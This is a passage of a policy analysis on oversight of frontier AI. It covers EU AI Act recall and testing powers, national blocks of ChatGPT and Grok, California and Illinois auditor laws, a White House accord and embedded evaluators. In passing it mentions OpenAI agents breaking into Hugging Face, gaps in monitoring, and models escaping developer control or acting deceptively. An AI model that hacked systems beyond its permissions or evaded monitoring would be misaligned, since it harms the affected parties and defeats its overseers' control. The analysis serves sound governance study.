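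Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Lieu. Their bills, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. President Trump, whose June executive order ruled out mandatory licences for new models, could veto any of these bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) predicts that bipartisan support will create some openings, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

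## European and national regulators: recalls and blocks

The European Union has already passed a law on shutting down AI models, while Congress is debating whether officials should have that power. Under the AI Act of 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Before then, national authorities had blocked AI services under laws about personal data and online content.

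### From an alert to a recall

Article 88 of the Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office. A national authority that is worried about a model can ask the Commission to act but can't enforce the rules for these models itself.

The European Commission recruited a panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons, and its 2025 rules require a majority of members to agree. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to investigate, and the Commission can investigate without one. Companies that build products on a model have their own complaints channel, which the Commission announced on 31 July.

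The Commission can then ask the developer for documents and other information. Under Article 91, it must explain the purpose of the request, set a deadline, and warn of the fines for misleading answers.

If the documents are not enough, the AI Office can test the model. Article 92 also lets it do this to investigate a systemic risk, which roughly means a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows this testing to include access to the weights and the servers that run the model. The Commission may ask for as much access as the developer's own staff have, or more. It can also make the developer turn off logs that would show what the testers did. It may appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they had with developers over at least the previous 12 months.

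Under the AI Act, the Commission decides what to examine, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine. METR and Redwood had a much weaker position when they studied the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI decided which week they could examine.

Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer, "where necessary and appropriate", to comply with its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before asking a developer to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found serious, substantiated grounds for concern. The clause on recalls contains no such condition, which leaves only the general "necessary and appropriate" test for the most drastic measure. The developer can also offer its own remedy, which the Commission can make binding.

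The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, meaning finished products, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawal keeps a product from reaching new customers, while a recall takes it back from people who already have it or disables it. A developer can do both to a hosted model by turning off access, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses an Article 93 "request" up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. But the Commission cannot shut a model down itself, so a developer willing to pay the fine could leave the model running.

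The developer has a right to respond. Recital 164, which explains Article 94, refers to the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance rules. Those rules require an authority to state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply before it acts. In urgent cases it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

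According to Recital 169, the EU's Court of Justice can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend a recall, though a judge can order a suspension. A customer such as Legion LegalTech, which sued over Fable 5 in the United States, would have more trouble in Europe because it would have to show that the recall was of "direct and individual concern" to it, a test that EU courts apply strictly.

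### A faster route to a ban

The Commission's July regulation also allows interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a case that could lead to a fine. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer broke the Act, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight. Like the AI Kill Switch Act, the regulation sets no time limit for such a ban and no conditions for lifting it.

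A developer could argue that the Commission had no authority to give itself this power. The Act lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in fines, and an emergency ban does not clearly fall under either. If the power is new, Kant's argument suggests that the legislature should have granted it, rather than the executive that will use it.

The Commission could reasonably rely on *Camera Care v Commission* (1980). In that case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures in competition cases even though the relevant regulation did not mention them, because a final decision might otherwise come too late to be of any use. The Commission could also argue that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the regulation only brings that decision forward. No court has yet ruled on the point for AI.

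### What the Commission has used so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office. Although the document was titled "Simple request for information", Article 101 allows a fine for failing to answer. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies may ignore a simple request about an AI system, but Article 91, which covers models, makes no such exception.

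The AI Office sent two sets of questions. One went to developers and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said it had left out some developers because it had been in close contact with them in recent months.

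On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had caused more trouble, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' replies, according to the news site Arab48, which pointed out that a request does not mean a company has broken the law. By early December, the Commission had apparently not ordered a recall, imposed a fine or opened a formal evaluation.

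It may not have been ready to do much more. In September it was still building secure facilities for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Forty staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

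### What signing the code of practice changes

The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but leaves most of the details open. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code of practice that supplies many of those details, after consulting companies and others. Its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

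Developers have the same legal duties under the Act whether or not they sign the code, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply, while other developers must find another way. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code and has promised them "increased trust". The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

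The code therefore gives both sides a public standard before any dispute begins. Anthropic had no such standard when Washington objected to Fable 5's safeguards. But neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines can bind a court, so a developer could follow the code and still lose a case. It could also fail to meet a commitment in the code without violating the Act.

The Commission also prefers to settle problems in private. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers if those talks fail. This is a sensible way to fix ordinary shortcomings, and a large developer may be much more candid in a meeting than in a legal reply. But the public cannot tell whether the Commission accepted a weak safeguard because the evidence was good or because it wanted to avoid a dispute.

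### Italy stops ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a fault in ChatGPT had shown some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which lets regulators limit or ban the use of such data. It said OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for training a model on it. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. Because he considered the order urgent, the authority's president issued it alone, subject to approval by the full board.

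OpenAI could hardly run ChatGPT in Italy without processing Italians' data, so it blocked users there. As with Fable 5, a narrow rule stopped a whole service. But OpenAI only needed to know which country a user was in, which an internet address usually shows, whereas Anthropic would have needed to know each user's nationality.

On 11 April, the authority published its conditions for lifting the order. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to explain how it used data, let people object to that use and have false information corrected or erased, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to rely on consent or a legitimate interest, rather than a contract with the user, as its legal basis for training. OpenAI could introduce a full age-verification system later.

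ChatGPT returned on 28 April. OpenAI had added privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check that relied on users to report their own age. It said it could erase false information about a person but did not yet have a technical way to correct it. The authority accepted this for the time being, although false information about people had been one of its reasons for the block.

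The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023) studied the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ChatGPT block, then recovered. They also found increased use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions. The block changed OpenAI's conduct but was less successful at keeping determined Italians away from ChatGPT.

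In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine for OpenAI's earlier breaches, including its failure to report the March 2023 leak to the authority. The authority also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period in question. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it in March 2026.

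The annulment does not show that the 2023 block was unlawful, because the case was about the later decision. In practice, the authority's power to stop the service had more effect than its power to punish. OpenAI changed its service within a month, while no court ruled on any part of the dispute for almost three years.

### Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok

Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in revealing clothes. Users could ask for this in a reply to someone else's photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly.

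On 10 January 2026, Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok. Its communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called sexual deepfakes made without consent a serious violation of human rights and dignity. The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for keeping banned content off their systems.

Malaysia followed a day later. Its communications regulator had sent X and xAI formal notices on 3 and 8 January, demanding safeguards that would prevent such images. In their replies, the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The regulator considered this inadequate because the victim has already been harmed by the time a user reports the abuse. Malaysian communications law makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive content.

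xAI had limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. It also said it would block users from generating such images in countries where they were illegal. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January after deciding that the safeguards were in place. Indonesia lifted its own on 1 February, after X had described its changes in a letter, and said it could restore the block if the abuse resumed.

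| | Type of law | Who carried out the block | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Personal data | OpenAI | About four weeks |
| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Obscene or offensive content | Internet carriers | 12 days |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Banned online content | Internet carriers | 22 days |

The changes cannot be attributed to the two governments alone, because xAI was also under pressure in much larger markets. British regulators opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one two days later. Users in Indonesia and Malaysia could also get around the blocks with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country.

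The European Commission also acted against Grok in January, opening an investigation under the Digital Services Act rather than blocking the service (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### General AI law and borrowed law

Indonesia and Malaysia could act against Grok without an AI law because their existing laws already covered the images it was producing. Officials could establish the problem by looking at the images and tell the company what had to stop, without knowing how the model worked or agreeing on how capable it was.

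Privacy law fitted ChatGPT less well. It covered the leaked conversations and the lack of notices, but most of the Italian authority's conditions would have done nothing to address the risk if the model had been good at hacking. Export law was an even worse fit for officials' concern about Fable 5's safeguards. Laws written for other purposes work best on AI when they already prohibit the harm in question. When officials use them to address a different problem, the company may comply without solving that problem, or lose its whole service because it has little practical way to comply.

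The AI Act covers dangers that older laws do not, such as a model escaping its developer's control. It also lets the Commission look for faults before anyone is hurt. But its terms are broader than those of the older laws, and developers and officials can reasonably disagree about whether a systemic risk is serious enough to justify a recall.

A general law can also have gaps, which legislators may fill after the use of laws written for other purposes reveals them. From 2 December 2026, an amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban takes effect 11 months after the Grok blocks, but it gives European officials a specific rule to enforce.

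### When the developer is abroad

Most frontier developers are American, so the Commission would usually be giving orders to a foreign company. The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and generally requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. The representative can respond to the Commission but does not control the model.

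The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market, since a developer that wants customers there has a reason to obey. It can threaten a fine based on worldwide turnover, but it would struggle to collect the money from a company with no assets in Europe, because courts rarely enforce foreign governments' fines.

In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, about its use of personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, but anyone could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them at home.

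A regulator can act without the developer's cooperation by ordering internet carriers to block a service, as Indonesia and Malaysia did. Because the carriers are within its territory, the regulator needs no help from abroad. But a block cuts off the whole service, whereas the developer could remove one dangerous ability and leave the rest of the model working.

A developer without a main office in the EU can also have more regulators to answer to. OpenAI had no such office when Italy acted in 2023, so each national data protection authority could deal with it separately. OpenAI established one in Ireland in February 2024, and the Irish authority then took the lead on new cross-border cases.

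The EU's power is least certain over models that developers never sell there. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the AI Act clearly covers models on the EU market but may not cover a model that a developer uses only internally. OpenAI did not intend to release the experimental model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, and the Commission cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. The institute suggests requiring developers to also report incidents involving internal models that foreseeably have a substantial effect in the EU, though it is unsure whether the present Act allows this.

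Before August, the Commission also depended on developers' goodwill for access to new models. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, OpenAI gave the Commission access to one, but it still lacked access to Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission can now demand access to models the Act covers, but the American government could forbid an American developer to provide it. It could do so with an order like the Fable 5 restrictions, under which Anthropic needed a licence to let foreign nationals use the model. Neither side would have to yield unless a treaty required it.

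### Whether procedure is worth the delay

A recall under the AI Act would probably take longer than the Fable 5 order, which came within hours, but procedure need not take months. Malaysia sent two notices and considered two replies in the eight days before it blocked Grok. If even eight days were too long, the Commission could use its interim power.

The Commission may lose more time investigating a problem than hearing a company's defence. In October it was still reading replies to questions it had sent in August, so shortening the ten days a company has to defend itself would have saved little time. A hearing can also prevent a serious mistake. If Commerce had let Anthropic test Amazon's finding on other models before issuing the order, officials would at least have known that those models could find the same flaws.

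The AI Act also meets some of Locke's and Kant's conditions. A legislature passed it, companies can read their duties in advance, and a court can overrule the Commission. A recall would mainly affect Europeans, whose elected Parliament and national governments passed the Act, whereas many of the people who lost Fable 5 had no vote in the United States. But the Commission would investigate the developer, decide the case and impose the fine, so the developer would not come before an impartial judge, as Locke requires, until it appealed.

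A published procedure is not enough if the rule behind it gives officials too much discretion. In 2022 Indonesia temporarily blocked PayPal and the games store Steam for missing a deadline to register with the ministry, using the regulation it later applied to Grok. The blocks had a legal basis, but a missed registration deadline is a much weaker reason to cut people off from a service than sexual images of children.

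If a company wins its appeal years later, a court can refund a fine, as the Rome case shows, but it can't make up for a month that a hospital spent without a model. EU judges can suspend a Commission decision within days if a developer shows that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious, irreparable harm. They usually regard lost revenue as reparable, so a large developer might have to wait for a full judgment while its customers go without the model.

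## Private auditors and standard-setters licensed by the state

A regulator with as few AI safety staff as the European Commission can license private bodies to judge whether developers follow the rules, while keeping the power to overrule their decisions. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 that give private auditors an official role, but these laws don't let auditors stop a model.

### Two designs for licensed regulators

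Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a voluntary scheme for the United States:

1. A legislature authorises a government body to license private organisations that oversee AI developers. It can license several, which then compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance.
2. A developer that wants certification picks one of them and shows that it meets a higher standard of care.
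3. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort (the law of compensation for harm) over a customer's misuse of its models.
4. The government can revoke the licence of an organisation that ignores violations. The developers it certified then lose their protection from lawsuits.

If Northgate had damaged the hospital networks it probed in the earlier example, the hospitals might have sued the developer for negligence. Under Ball's scheme, they could not sue a certified developer, and Northgate might have no money to pay them. Victims of misuse would give up a claim in exchange for better safeguards beforehand, which is worthwhile only if the licensed bodies are strict. Courts often blame the person who chose to commit the crime, so developers that expect to win such cases would gain little from certification and might not want it.

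The protection would not have helped OpenAI after its agents broke into Hugging Face, because no customer was misusing them. It would also leave in place consumer protection law, the basis for the Federal Trade Commission's investigation.

Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. Lawmakers have usually defined frontier models by features such as the computing power used in training. He points out that some of these definitions missed the first "reasoning" models, which were plainly at the frontier. He would regulate companies rather than individual models, and would cover the models they use only internally. A licensed body could also pass safety information between competitors, who risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly.

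*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes a compulsory version. The government would set the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators that can achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which.

A reckless developer could opt out of Ball's scheme but not theirs. The government would judge the regulators by results, which works well for frequent harms. If self-driving cars under one regulator crashed twice as often as those under the others, officials would soon notice. It works much less well for catastrophes, since several years without one would not show that a regulator was any good.

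### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, had campaigned for one of them, SB 813. An early draft of that bill gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, much as Ball had proposed, but the enacted law does not.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs California's Government Operations Agency to designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could show the audit to a jury as evidence of care, but the jury could still find the developer negligent.

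The developer may pay the organisation market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. Grounds for removal will include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or carry out an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. To register, an auditor must describe its methods and pay a fee, but the law doesn't require an exam. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Complaints about accountants go to the state board that already licenses them.

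The law bars auditors from reviewing their own work or having a financial interest that would impair their independence. It also keeps people off an audit if they held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final text bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit.

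Small evaluators may also struggle to pay the registration fees. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), which analysed an earlier draft of the bill, reports the agency's 2025 estimate that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Large accounting firms could afford this more easily than a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in models.

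### What Illinois enacted

Illinois went further on 6 July by making audits compulsory. California's and New York's laws on frontier developers do not require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois bill, SB 315, passed the House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an outside auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The auditor must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the payment cannot depend on the audit's result.

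The auditor checks whether the developer has published the required safety documents and followed its own safety framework. Illinois requires the framework to cover certain subjects but lets the developer set most of the limits. If a company dropped a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the next auditor would judge the company against the weaker framework.

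The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can limit reading to its own premises and restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention interviews with staff. Its whistleblower protection covers reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not to the auditor.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a copy and send one to the state. It may remove trade secrets and security details from both copies, so the private auditor may know more than the officials who are supposed to act on its findings. If the auditor finds a violation, only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation, which is about 80 minutes of sales for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

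| | Who approves the auditor | Must the developer use one? | Who pays | Can the auditor stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Government body | No | Probably the developer | No |
| Regulatory markets | Government | Yes | Developer | Only if the government grants that power |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Usually the developer | No |
| California AB 1405 | Same agency, by registration | No | Usually the developer | No |
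| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | No |

Illinois therefore requires frontier developers to hire auditors but has no scheme for approving them. For its Illinois audit, a developer could choose an organisation designated under California's approval scheme, which does not require frontier developers to hire the auditors it approves.

### The White House accord

At the White House on 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord on oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia as the signatories. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign.

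The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee review the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026), though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarised its terms in Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

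Still, the accord may produce audits sooner than the state laws. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Illinois will not require an audit until 2028. But a company faces no set penalty for missing one of the accord's deadlines, and it can keep its model running after a bad report.

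### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei and Altman had already promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with much the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it hopes to do this kind of work, but the timing of the warning signs supports its case. OpenAI's staff had seen them weeks before the attack, and a yearly audit could easily have missed them.

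Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators test a developer's specific safety claims and publish what they find. For example, if a developer says its monitoring covers every test, an evaluator can look for tests without monitoring, a gap OpenAI had in July.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. However, its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with Anthropic and so could lose far more than an audit fee if it upset Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying for Accenture's evaluation,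 and that a group of evaluators published an open letter against such commercial ties.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators for its November pilot. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he says the agreements fall short of the access Altman promised, though they may satisfy the White House accord. Since no law backs the promise, OpenAI can respond that it never signed a contract to provide more.

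Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees that autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Neither the accord nor the Illinois law clearly protects them.

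### How much power Congress can give a private body

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private bodies, including auditors of AI developers. The leading case is *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let the companies that mined more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree with representatives of most miners on maximum working hours. The agreement would bind the remaining companies. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave power to private parties whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they would control.

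Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a revised scheme. Boards of coal producers used their knowledge of the industry to propose minimum prices, which a government commission could approve, reject or change.

The signatories of the White House accord have agreed to meet regularly and develop standards, which the accord says could eventually become law. If Congress made those standards binding automatically, OpenAI and Google could write rules for a start-up that competed with them, as the large mines could for the small ones. If an agency could review and change the standards first, this would be much closer to the arrangement the Court upheld.

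In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court again allowed a private body to help a regulator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies to subsidise service for poor households, rural areas, schools and libraries. A private non-profit estimates how much money the programme needs, and the FCC uses the estimate to set the charge. The Court held, by six votes to three, that this was lawful because the FCC kept the final decision, even though the charge takes effect if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

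That allows fairly weak supervision. An AI agency could probably adopt an auditor's recommendation without repeating all the tests, as long as it could reject the recommendation. But officials might never reject one, since they would have hired the auditor for expertise they lacked. Philosophers who object to privatisation would still regard the decision as private, even if an official had signed it.

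These rulings concern federal power. State constitutions have their own limits on private delegation, and federal due process also applies to the states. The California and Illinois laws seem safe for now because an auditor's opinion does not bind anyone.

### FINRA as a model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private regulator with real power. This non-profit oversees American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency. Most firms that deal in securities with the public must belong to it. Fees from all its members help fund it, so no broker chooses its own examiner. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them.

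Suppose FINRA's staff accuse a broker of taking improper fees from customers' accounts. The case goes through several stages:

1. A FINRA hearing panel decides whether the broker broke the rules. It can impose a fine, suspend the broker or expel it.
2. The broker can appeal to a second body inside FINRA.
3. The broker can then ask the SEC, which looks at the case afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty.
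4. If the SEC rules against it, the broker can go to a federal appeals court.

A FINRA fine normally takes effect only after the SEC has finished its review, but an expulsion takes effect at once unless somebody suspends it. Alpine Securities, a small broker in Utah, challenged this use of immediate expulsion. A FINRA panel had found that Alpine misused customers' money, partly by charging some of them $5,000 a month to keep an account open, and ordered it to stop. FINRA later accused Alpine of continuing and began a fast-track case to expel it.

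In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and a win at the SEC might have come too late to revive it. The court was deciding only whether Alpine was likely to win. It let FINRA's case against the firm continue and did not declare FINRA unconstitutional.

The same reasoning would matter if Congress required every frontier developer to belong to a private safety body. Expelling a developer would shut down all its models, and a hospital using one could lose service before any public official had looked at the evidence. A court that followed *Alpine* would probably want an agency to review an expulsion before it took effect. The body could still recommend a shutdown, and the agency could have a day or two to accept or reject it. In an emergency, the developer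 could itself stop the model in the meantime, as OpenAI did with its agents.

Less severe powers would cause fewer legal problems. If an auditor withdrew a certificate under Ball's scheme, the developer would be exposed to lawsuits but could keep operating. An auditor could also give the outside approval for restarting training after an accident, since no customer would lose a service while an agency checked the decision.

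### Will the auditors be strict enough?

Private bodies have an advantage in expertise. They can pay more than a government department, hire people for a single project and change their tests without waiting for a legislature. METR and Apollo already employ some of the few people who know how to examine a frontier model for deceptive behaviour. But licensing can still be slow. California has given itself until 2028 to write criteria for its auditors and until 2029 to open the register.

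The main danger is that developers will look for lenient auditors. An auditor may lose next year's contract if it fails a client, and will attract business if it is known for passing everyone. Credit rating agencies faced this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and could switch to an agency that gave higher ratings. Banning payment that depends on the audit's result, as in California and Illinois, does not remove the pressure to be lenient, because the auditor still wants the client to return.

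Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited polluted less.

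The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show which mattered most. Pollution is easier to measure than the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, and repeating an audit helps little if experts disagree about what the results mean. But the experiment is good evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor affects what the auditor reports. Illinois has the developer choose and pay its own auditor. A state could instead collect a fee from every large developer and assign the auditors itself, much as FINRA's members fund an examiner they did not choose.

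This remedy works less well when there are very few auditors. METR has worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a random draw might offer little choice. A state would also hesitate to punish a body it could not replace. If one organisation had certified three of the five leading developers under Ball's scheme, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. Ball's penalty gives developers a reason to avoid a careless certifier, but officials would find it harder to use against a certifier with many developers.
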